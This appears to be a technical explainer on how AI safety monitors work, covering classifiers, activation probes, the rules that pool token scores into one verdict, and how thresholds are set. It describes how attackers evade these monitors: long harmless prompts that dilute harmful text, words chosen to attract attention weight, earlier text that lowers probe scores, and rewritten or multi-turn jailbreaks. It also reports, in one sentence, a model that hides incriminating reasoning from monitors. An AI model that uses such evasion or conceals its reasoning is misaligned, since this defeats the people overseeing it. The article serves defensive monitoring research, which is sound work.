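The difference in detector size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The developers based the exchange classifier on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the old output classifier was a smaller model. The new system therefore used a more capable model to check answers and also gave that model the prompt, and either change could have reduced the number of vulnerabilities. An output-only classifier of the same size as the exchange classifier would have separated the two effects, but the developers didn't include one.

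The larger detector also accounts for the 50% increase in compute, which applies to the monitors and not to the whole service. If the old monitors had added 20% to the compute needed to run a model, the exchange classifier would add 30%.

Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade such monitors when told to.

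### How extra context can hide harm

Giving a detector the prompt helps it interpret the answer, but harmless text in the prompt can also make a harmful answer harder to detect. The user controls most of the prompt and can make it very long. An output-only classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so the extra text can't make it miss a harmful answer.

A long, harmless prompt could draw most of a detector's attention away from harmful text in the answer. Suppose a 500-token answer contains 20 harmful tokens, each with an attention score 5 points higher than that of each harmless token. Under the simple softmax formula for attention weights, those 20 tokens receive about 86% of the weight if the detector reads only the answer. If it also reads a harmless prompt of 100,000 tokens, their share falls to about 3%.

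A trained classifier may do better than this. Sharma and colleagues included long attacks in their training data, which could help. But the red-teaming comparison doesn't settle how well exchange classifiers resist dilution, because it doesn't report results by prompt length.

An operator could run an exchange classifier and an output-only classifier together. The exchange classifier would catch answers that make sense only with the prompt, and the output-only classifier would still catch openly harmful answers after a very long prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests this combination as an extra layer of defence but tests the exchange classifier only on its own. Running both would take more compute, and a disguised answer after a long prompt could still get past them.

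## Training a detector on the model's internal activations

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the monitored model's activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It works only if harmful content already shifts those activations in a consistent way, because the probe can't interpret text by itself.

### From labelled exchanges to token scores

A developer can train a linear probe in six steps:

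1. Collect exchanges between users and a model, and label each one harmful or harmless. For the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the developers used about a quarter of the synthetic exchanges on which they had trained their text classifiers. More examples didn't improve it.
2. Run each exchange through the monitored model to obtain the activations. With 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, a 1,000-token exchange produces about 377 megabytes. The developers found it quicker to recompute activations during training than to save and reload them.
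3. Choose the layers. The probe can use the vector from one layer, or several layers' vectors joined into one long vector.
4. Rescale the activations to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025).
5. Adjust the probe's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from the labels. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from relying on chance patterns in the training data.
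6. Apply the finished probe to each new token while the monitored model writes its answer.

The score for the token at position *t* is

*p*(*t*) = σ(*W* · *x*(*t*) + *b*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x*(*t*) is the vector of activations at position *t*.
- *W* is the list of weights, one for each number in *x*(*t*). The dot means that the probe multiplies each weight by its matching number and adds up the products.
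- *b* is the bias, a single number that shifts the result for every token by the same amount.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- *p*(*t*) is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text up to position *t*.

The number inside the brackets, *W* · *x*(*t*) + *b*, is called the logit, or *z*(*t*). If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −1, the logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score about 82%.

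The formula also takes little compute, because it needs only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier based on Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, which is about 21,000 times as many. This ratio depends on the dimensions assumed for the 27B model, but it would still be over 5,000 if that model had twice as many layers and each were twice as wide.

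### One label for many tokens

The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe has to decide at every token whether to stop the answer, and most of the tokens in an exchange labeled harmful may be harmless.

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 300 tokens, which explain how a company's login system works. In exchange A, the model then writes 50 tokens of code to break into the system. In exchange B, it writes 50 tokens explaining how to secure it. The label is 1 for A and 0 for B. Later text can't affect earlier activations in a causal model, so the probe receives identical vectors for the two openings and must give them identical scores.

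The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy. If *p* is the probe's estimated probability of harm, the loss at each token is −ln *p* when the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is harmless. For a token in the shared opening, the two exchanges together contribute −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe to score a harmless explanation as 50% likely to be harmful. This is a reasonable estimate of whether the exchange will turn harmful, but it is a poor reason to stop the answer before anything harmful has appeared.

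*Constitutional Classifiers++* changes the training in two ways. It averages the logits of neighbouring tokens, and it gives more weight to the positions where the probe finds the most evidence of harm. The average at position *t* covers that token and the 15 before it:

*s*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16

As in Self-Monitor, the averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

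The loss is still binary cross-entropy, calculated from the averaged logits, but each position now has the weight

*w*(*t*) = e^(*s*(*t*)/τ) / Σ e^(*s*(*u*)/τ)

where the sum covers every position *u* in the exchange that has a full 16-token window. This is the same softmax function that attention uses, so the weights add up to one. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the weights favour high logits. A very high temperature makes them all equal, as in ordinary training, and the developers set it to 1.

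The two exchanges about the login system show the effect. Assume the probe scores the last 50 tokens well, at about 95% in A and 5% in B. The table gives the combined loss for two ways of scoring the opening, leaving out the 16-token averaging for simplicity.

| | Opening scored at 5% | Opening scored at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 2.67 | 1.20 |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 0.14 | 0.88 |

Training pushes the probe towards whichever option has the lower loss, which is 50% under the ordinary loss but the correct low score under the weighted loss. In exchange A, the 300 harmless tokens receive only 1.5% of the weight when the probe scores them at 5%, so their mismatch with the harmful label hardly affects the loss.

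The weighted loss also penalizes false alarms heavily. If ten positions in a harmless 350-token exchange have an averaged logit of 5 and the rest have −3, the ordinary loss is 0.19 and the weighted loss is 4.95. This suits a streaming monitor, where one false alarm is enough to stop an answer.

The weights come from the probe's own predictions, so they can't separate harmless text from harmful text until the probe starts to. Early in training, when all the logits are similar, the weighted loss behaves much like the ordinary one.

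Once the probe is in use, it replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average:

*m*(*t*) = α·*z*(*t*) + (1 − α)·*m*(*t* − 1)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly older tokens lose their influence. The software only has to store one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

The two averages react at different speeds. An α of 2/17 gives past tokens the same average age as a 16-token window does. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when harmful text begins, this moving average rises above zero at the sixth harmful token, and the window average does so at the ninth. An operator should therefore choose the threshold using moving-average scores, even though the probe was trained with the window average.

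Both methods limit dilution by distant harmless text. Text outside the 16-token window doesn't enter the window average, and its influence on the moving average soon fades. But a four-token harmful phrase always shares a full window with 12 other tokens, and earlier text can still change the activations themselves through the monitored model's attention.

### How well the probe detected attacks

The developers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included none of these red-teamers' exchanges. The developers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then measured how many attacks got harmful answers without being flagged.

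A probe that used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than a text classifier about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

Averaging and softmax weighting each reduced the number of attacks the probe let through, and using both worked best. Windows of about 16 tokens gave the best results, while much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. The combination also beat a loss based on the highest score so far. That loss resembles streaming use, where one high score stops the answer, but it makes training harder because each prediction updates the probe based on only one position.

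The developers cut the test data to a maximum of 20,000 tokens. The 1.4% result is therefore weak evidence of how the probe would handle a harmful request hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. In Kramár and colleagues' test, one simple detector missed nearly every attack of that kind. The developers also used recorded attacks, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. And they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared, which may understate the attacks' success rate.

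The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, possibly because it relies more on a conversation's subject and less on its purpose. Their refusal rates on WildChat were still equal, perhaps because most ordinary conversations have little to do with laboratory science. A biology student could therefore face a refusal rate higher than 0.1%.

### Linear probes and retrained layers

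Cunningham and colleagues had earlier compared linear probes with an option between a probe and a full text classifier. They copied the monitored model's last layer and trained the copy to label prompts "harmful" or "not" using the activations from the layers below. Because the copy is separate from the original layer, it doesn't change the monitored model's answers.

They also tested three linear probes. A mean-token probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average. A moving-average probe scores each token, applies an exponential moving average (α = 0.5), and takes the highest value. A suffix probe adds a question asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then scores the last token.

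The researchers trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. The test set included about 4,000 harmful prompts made by disguising a fixed set of dangerous questions, and another 2,500 from red-teamers. They compared the share of harmful prompts each detector caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, weighting the ranges 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10% equally. They reported the compute each detector used as a percentage of the compute needed to run the monitored model.

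| Detector | Approximate added compute | Performance relative to separate text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-token probe | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

The compute estimates for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative because Anthropic doesn't publish the dimensions of its models, but the ranking is still informative. The researchers trained the mean-token and moving-average probes in the same way, so the gap between them comes from how they combine evidence across tokens. Averaging over a whole prompt weakens the signal from a short harmful passage when the rest of the text is harmless.

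The retrained layer performed much better than any of the linear probes. The layer contains its own attention, so it can combine evidence from different parts of a prompt in ways a linear probe can't. That could explain the advantage, though this attention is also another place where harmless text can dilute the evidence. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one.

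Developers should be careful about choosing a detector by its results on text like its training data. The partially retrained models had a much higher loss on such text than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test. Cunningham and colleagues think the partially retrained ones generalised better to unfamiliar prompts because they were based on a larger model.

The comparison covers only prompts, and the small text classifiers might have done better with more training. It also didn't test the probes against attackers who target them directly, because the red-teamers had attacked other Claude models and had no access to these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be weaker under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. However, *Activation Monitoring* (2024) reports that probes resisted adversarial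 pressure better than text classifiers, however much access the attacker had.

### Whether hazards stay readable when the task ignores them

In most of these tests, the harmful request is the main task, so the model has to process it to answer. A monitor that resists diversion also has to detect harmful text that the model has little reason to use, such as weapon instructions in a document it is spell-checking.

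When a passage comes before the user's instruction, a linear probe gives it the same scores whether the user asks for a summary, a translation or a word count, because later text can't change earlier activations. The moving average also stays the same, but the suffix probe's score can depend on the instruction because the probe reads a token that comes after it.

An instruction before the passage can change the model's activations on it. A direct test would place different instructions before the same harmful passage and compare the probe's scores on the passage itself. None of the studies described here does this for hazardous content, so the available evidence is indirect.

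In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with harmless properties of text, such as verb tense and dialect. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the word at some point. The lens can therefore list the words a model is most disposed to say, even if they never appear in its answer.

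The researchers put one of two questions before the same passage. One asked the model to predict the next word, which required using a property of the text without naming it. The other asked it to name the property. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model only had to predict that word, it chose an adjective, but the lens didn't show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When the model had to name the part of speech, the lens showed words for "adjective" at three positions.

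The task therefore changed what the lens showed, even though the model used the same information both times. A monitor that looks only for words like "weapon" or "danger" in the lens could miss hazards that the task doesn't require the model to name. The task doesn't affect every property this way. In another experiment, the name of a passage's language appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the text.

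A trained linear probe can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The instruction usually made the name of the imagined property much more prominent in the lens. They also used linear probes for the real properties, after removing the parts that overlapped with the lens. The instruction moved these probes' scores by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved them by three to six.

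This suggests that a linear probe can detect what a text contains even when an instruction changes what the model would say about it. But the test used only 24 examples for each property, and its instructions were to imagine something false rather than ignore something true. Hazard is also less clear-cut than verb tense or programming language, since it can depend on the purpose of a whole conversation. Another reason for caution is that earlier text reversed the output of a linear classifier for truth in Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day experiment.

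In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. The lens already showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the model reached the user's request. With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe" and "safely". The researchers found a similar pattern across ten prompts in which users described hazards without seeming to notice them. The pattern was much weaker in the model before assistant training.

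The model detected these dangers without being asked to look for them, which is encouraging for monitoring. However, an overdose affects what counts as a helpful answer, so it wasn't really irrelevant to the task. The difference between the two versions of the model also suggests that developers should retest a probe whenever they retrain the monitored model.

A competing task can also affect where information appears. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about a subject, such as citrus fruits, and solving an arithmetic problem. Where the lens showed one of these two mental tasks, it showed the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control test. Words for the subject still appeared somewhere in the copied sentence almost as often as without the arithmetic. A monitor that reads only one position could therefore miss information visible a few tokens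 away, which is a reason to score every token.

Even if a hazard remains readable, the probe will flag it only if the training labels mark such cases as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* labels an exchange harmful when it contains content that requires a refusal. Under that rule, someone might reasonably label a spelling check of a document containing weapon instructions as harmless, and the probe would then learn not to flag such cases. To catch them, an operator needs training examples that pair harmful passages with unrelated instructions and are labeled according to the passage rather than the task.

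## Combining token scores so that a short harmful passage still counts

The operator flags whole texts, so a probe needs an aggregation rule that turns thousands of token scores into one number. Under some rules, the scores of harmless text outweigh those of a short harmful passage, so the probe can miss the passage even if it scores every token in it correctly. Other rules preserve the passage's score but also preserve every false alarm.

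### Four aggregation rules

The formulas below use the logit *z*(*t*) as the token's score, so positive scores indicate harm, and *n* is the number of tokens. The simplest rule is the mean, which gives every token the same weight:

mean = [*z*(1) + *z*(2) + … + *z*(*n*)] / *n*

An attention-weighted average uses a second learned score, *a*(*t*), to decide how much each token counts:

attention-weighted score = Σ e^*a*(*t*) · *z*(*t*) / Σ e^*a*(*t*)

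The probe computes its weights *a*(*t*) from the same activations as *z*(*t*). These weights are separate from the monitored model's own attention.

The maximum keeps only the highest token score:

maximum = max over *t* of *z*(*t*)

The maximum of rolling means averages each run of *w* neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

rolling score = max over *t* of [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − *w* + 1)] / *w*

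McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared all four rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using probes for conversations with serious real-world consequences. They credit the attention-weighted form to Kantamneni and colleagues, and believe they were the first to use the maximum of rolling means in a probe. Kramár and colleagues point out that other text classifiers had long taken the maximum over short windows.

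Kramár and colleagues built larger versions for Gemini. A small neural network first processes each token's activations, and several heads then score the result, each with its own weights. Their attention probe adds up the heads' weighted averages. Their MultiMax probe adds up the heads' maxima instead:

MultiMax score = Σ over heads *h* of [max over *t* of *z*ₕ(*t*)]

Each head can take its maximum from a different token. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result.

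### One passage in texts of different lengths

Suppose ten neighbouring harmful tokens each score +6 and every other token scores −1. The attention-weighted rule gives the harmful tokens a lead of 5, so *a*(*t*) is 5 points higher for them than for the rest. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the mean is

(10 × 6 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.993

The harmful tokens receive 10·e^5 / (10·e^5 + 9,990), or about 12.9%, of the attention weight. The attention-weighted score is therefore 0.129 × 6 − 0.871, or about −0.095. The maximum score is 6. The rolling score with a ten-token window is also 6, because one window contains exactly the ten harmful tokens.

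| Tokens in the text | Mean | Attention-weighted | Maximum | Ten-token rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.30 | 5.60 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 3.20 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | −0.095 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −0.99 | 6 | 6 |

If the operator flags scores above zero, the mean misses the passage in any text longer than 70 tokens. Attention weighting raises this limit to about 8,900 tokens. Catching the passage in a million tokens would require a lead of about 9.7.

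A lead of 5 is plausible. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in each head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74. These heads belong to language models, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a probe would learn.

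Attention weights can also favour the wrong words in a short text. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt that their probe classified as low-stakes because it put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", even though it gave "jammer" a high score for stakes. An attacker could try to exploit this by adding respectable words that attract weight. If the probe used the maximum token score instead, the result would still be at least as high as the score for "jammer".

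All four rules can run while the text arrives. The mean needs a running total, the maximum needs the highest score so far, and the rolling mean also needs the last few scores. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention head needs only its current average, *A*, and its total weight, *Z*. When a new token arrives, the update is

new *A* = *A* + *β* · (*z* − *A*), where *β* = e^*a* / (*Z* + e^*a*)

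Under this update, dilution builds up as harmless tokens accumulate. After 10,000 harmless tokens with *a* = 0, a harmful token with *a* = 5 moves the average only 1.5% of the way towards its own score.

### How a maximum multiplies false alarms

A maximum gives one mistaken score the power to flag a whole text. Suppose each harmless token has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a false spike above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one spike in *n* tokens is

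1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*n*

The chance of flagging a harmless text is about 9.5% for 10,000 tokens and 99.995% for a million. To flag only 1% of harmless million-token texts, the probe would need an error rate of about one in 100 million tokens.

False spikes cluster in certain subjects, so real errors aren't independent. This reduces the share of texts with at least one spike, but also means a chemist or security engineer may trigger the monitor repeatedly. A single word can be enough to cause a false alarm. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency".

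With a ten-token rolling mean, one false spike of +6 among scores of −1 gives an average of −0.3 and no flag, but two such spikes in the same window raise the average to 0.4 and trigger a flag.

Attention weighting inside the window can remove this protection. If the one false spike has an attention lead of 5, it receives 94% of the window's weight and raises the window's score to 5.6. Kramár and colleagues' rolling attention probe therefore suppresses false spikes only when it gives them little attention.

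A longer window suppresses more spikes but also dilutes short passages. McKenzie and colleagues used windows of 40 tokens. A window that size with ten harmful tokens would still score 0.75, but one with five would score −0.125 and go undetected. The length of the whole text no longer matters, but the developer has to choose the shortest passage the probe should catch.

### Text added before or after the passage

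Taking a maximum also gives a useful guarantee about text that comes later. Because the monitored model is causal, if a prompt has *n* tokens and an attacker adds *m* more at the end, the first *n* scores stay the same. Writing *M*(*n*) for the highest score in the first *n* tokens,

*M*(*n* + *m*) = max{*M*(*n*), *z*(*n* + 1), …, *z*(*n* + *m*)} ≥ *M*(*n*)

Adding text at the end can raise the maximum token score but can't lower it. The same holds for MultiMax, which adds up several maxima, and for the maximum of rolling means, because later text doesn't change any completed window. But later harmless tokens can lower the mean and the attention-weighted average.

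When an attack opens with a harmful request and continues with a million tokens of code, taking the maximum token score guarantees that the probe flags the whole text if it flags the request alone at the same threshold. However, a harmless explanation can't cancel an earlier false alarm. If someone asks how a poison works and then explains that they are writing a safety leaflet, the explanation can't lower the score from their first sentence.

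The guarantee doesn't cover text placed before the request, which can change the activations throughout the harmful passage. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day prompts had this effect on classifiers for truth and ethics. If the earlier text lowers the score of every harmful token, no aggregation rule can recover the lost evidence.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe's score could fall when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary. The itinerary could have diluted the attention weights, changed the activations, or done both. A developer could separate these causes by comparing the token scores on the harassment request with and without the itinerary.

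### Million-token prompts in the Gemini study

In a January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (fewer than 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The probes read a single layer halfway through the model.

The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They set its threshold on the same data, which contained no long prompts. The long harmless prompts in the final test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and combined ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories. The researchers built the long attacks similarly.

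| Aggregation rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention-weighted | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention (the researchers' selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
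| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.12% | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention-weighted in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0% | 82.14% |

Nearly all of these percentages are consistent with a test of 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts. If those counts are right, the mean missed 229 attacks, the attention-weighted probe missed 203, and the selected probe missed 7. The difference between the worst and best rules is far too large to be chance, but a gap of one or two percentage points represents only a few attacks.

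The results for the mean and the attention-weighted probe match the worked example. The paper describes the attention probe's problem as "overtriggering on long contexts", which normally means too many false alarms, but the probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. The paper's other explanation, that MultiMax prevents dilution of the harmful signal, fits these results better.

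Training on long prompts largely solved the attention probe's problem, perhaps by teaching it to score harmful tokens further above the rest. But this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. A million-token prompt can produce about 8 gigabytes of activations from a single layer. The full set of long prompts didn't fit in the processors' fast memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe did almost as well after training only on short prompts, which makes it more practical for a team that expects to retrain often.

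Encouragingly, the selected probe also caught many long attacks, even though some came after almost a million tokens of code. Ordinary code apparently didn't change the activations enough to hide most requests. But the study doesn't report results by position, and it used code from existing repositories, whereas an attacker could write the earlier text specifically to lower the probe's scores.

### Why some maxima flagged so much harmless code

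The threshold is one likely cause of MultiMax's false alarms. Longer texts have higher maximum token scores even when nothing in them is harmful. If token scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A threshold set on short prompts would then be too low for long ones. MultiMax adds up this increase across its heads, which could help explain why the version with 20 heads did so much worse than the one with 10.

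Another set of results in the same paper supports this explanation. When the researchers chose probes and thresholds with less emphasis on missed attacks, the 20-head version flagged 23.40% of long harmless prompts instead of 82.14%, and missed 0.87% of long attacks. The probe trained with attention weighting and used with MultiMax flagged 3.82% of harmless prompts instead of 43.97%, and missed 2.16% of attacks. The mean and the ordinary attention probe still missed 100% and 92.21% of long attacks.

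Changing how token scores are combined after training may cause further false alarms. An attention probe can give an irrelevant token almost no weight during training, so training does little to lower that token's harm score. If the developer then switches to taking the maximum score, a high score on such a token can get a harmless prompt flagged. Training with the maximum from the start avoids this problem, and the 10-head MultiMax probe trained that way flagged far fewer harmless prompts in the main comparison.

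*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a related problem inside neural networks. It trained a network with softmax attention to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. Replacing the softmax with a hard maximum removed dilution, but the network then gave the right answer for only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. Training on small sets had not corrected small errors in how the network ranked very similar items. Veličković and colleagues also warn that making a trained model's attention completely sharp can lower accuracy.

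A developer could instead sharpen the attention gradually as the text grows. On a different task, *Attention at Absolute Zero* found that adjusting the softmax with the logarithm of the number of competing items gave correct answers at every size tested. In the worked example, if the lead grew in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, it would rise from 5 at 1,000 tokens to 10 at a million. The ten harmful tokens would then keep 18% of the weight, enough for a score of about +0.26. Kramár and colleagues don't report trying this on their probes, and it would also give more weight to any harmless token that already gets too much.

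### Searching for a better rule automatically

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. An early successful design was a MultiMax probe with a learned weight for each head. The best final design also used the lowest scores from each head and a gate that could strengthen or weaken each token's score.

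AlphaEvolve's final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. Overall, it performed about as well as the selected probe. The comparison on long prompts is slightly biased toward AlphaEvolve because its search used some of those prompts to judge candidate designs, though it did not train the candidates on them.

Both of these designs may also lose the guarantee that later text cannot lower the score. They multiply the pooled scores by learned weights, and the published description doesn't require those weights to be positive. If a head has a negative weight, a higher maximum in that head would lower the final score. A developer who wants the guarantee should restrict the weights to positive values or test what happens when harmless text follows an attack.

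### Harm without a short, obvious passage

Taking a maximum works less well when the evidence is spread throughout a text. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes for assessing stakes on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with AI systems. The attention-weighted average and the mean did better overall than either the maximum or the maximum of 40-token rolling means. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. The two maximum rules came close to the others only on a set of medical conversations, where particular words may have revealed the stakes.

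Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their designs on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news. Attention probes matched or slightly beat the alternatives when training and test texts came from the same source. An operator therefore has reason to use a maximum only if they expect short harmful passages in texts much longer than the training examples.

The Gemini study also included multi-turn attacks and rewritten attacks, neither of which relies on length. For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each harmful request into part of a story, and another automated check confirmed that the response was still harmful.

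| Detector | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 26.25% | 42.46% | 11.48% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 32.05% | 27.61% | 6.56% |
| Attention-weighted in training, MultiMax in use | 2.70% | 3.94% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.51% | 20.65% | 19.67% |

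The selected probe missed more than a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over two-fifths of the rewritten ones. Its ten-token windows cover only seven or eight English words, so it depends on the monitored model to gather evidence from the rest of the conversation. The small number of multi-turn training examples probably also contributed to the misses. One MultiMax version caught nearly all of these attacks, but it also flagged most of the harmless conversations about security.

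The selected probe did much better on well-known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of odd characters after the request. It missed 2.41% of them, compared with 70.48% for the mean. The ordinary attention probe missed 2.40%, so resisting this kind of attack doesn't require taking the maximum token score.

### Requiring evidence from several windows

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to reduce the false alarms that isolated keywords cause. They averaged token scores over 16-token windows, as the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does during training. But instead of the softmax weighting used there, they trained their probe on the average of the eight highest windows:

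top-*K* score = (sum of the *K* highest window averages) / *K*, with *K* = 8

The ten-token passage from the worked example would score about 3.3 under this rule, however long the text is. Seven of the top eight windows contain all ten harmful tokens and average 3.375 each, and the eighth contains nine of them and averages 2.94. Later text still can't lower the score, because it can only replace these windows with higher-scoring ones.

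Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the rule does not require eight separate pieces of evidence. A single extreme token appears in 16 windows and can raise all of the top eight. If one token scored +40 and the others −1, the top-*K* score would be about 1.6. Averaging over 16 tokens provides most of the protection against a moderate spike. A developer who wants separate pieces of evidence would have to choose windows that don't overlap.

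He and colleagues also penalised the probe during training when its window scores varied widely within a harmless conversation, which discourages a sharp peak at a technical term. They did not apply the penalty to harmful conversations, because these can contain several separate harmful passages and applying it there usually made detection worse.

They compared the rules on questions about chemical weapons and ordinary science, using a score from 0 to 100 that puts more emphasis on low false positive rates. These are averages over repeated training runs:

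| Training rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 |
| Softmax-weighted windows | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Top eight windows | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Top eight windows with the penalty | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |

The full method did best with all three models, but it beat softmax weighting by only two or three points, which is about how much the Llama results varied between training runs. The gap between rolling attention and the other rules was larger, so the probe that did well on million-token code prompts isn't necessarily the best choice for chemistry.

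These weapons-related conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the experiment didn't test the method on very long texts. He and colleagues also replace the top-*K* average with a moving average when the probe is in use. If the operator stops an answer whenever the moving average crosses a threshold, the decision again depends on a maximum, and a false alarm has more chances to occur as the text grows. He and colleagues found that long professional discussions full of technical terms still caused errors, because sustained harmless expertise can produce the same steady high scores as a harmful plan.

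## Setting the threshold without blocking legitimate work

After an aggregation rule reduces a text to one score, the operator has to choose the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts, but it also flags more legitimate ones, such as a security engineer's questions about an attack they are trying to stop.

### Choosing and checking a threshold

An operator can set the threshold in three steps:

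1. Decide what false positive rate is tolerable on traffic like the service's own.
2. Score harmless texts from validation data, which played no part in training, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within that rate.
3. Keep that threshold and measure both the false positive rate and unsafe recall on different data.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set their thresholds this way with a target of 1%. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. Because only ten prompts score that high, the true false-positive rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. Lower targets need more data. For a target of 0.05%, the operator would need 20,000 harmless prompts to have even ten above the threshold.

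The final test needs a large sample too. A monitor that flags none of 250 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%, the operator would need about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single flag.

The test data should also differ in kind from the validation data, because users will send texts that the operator didn't anticipate. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then tested them on coding prompts. At the same threshold, their 20-head MultiMax probe flagged most of the long harmless prompts but only 1.12% of the short coding ones, so a test without long prompts would have missed the problem.

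### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

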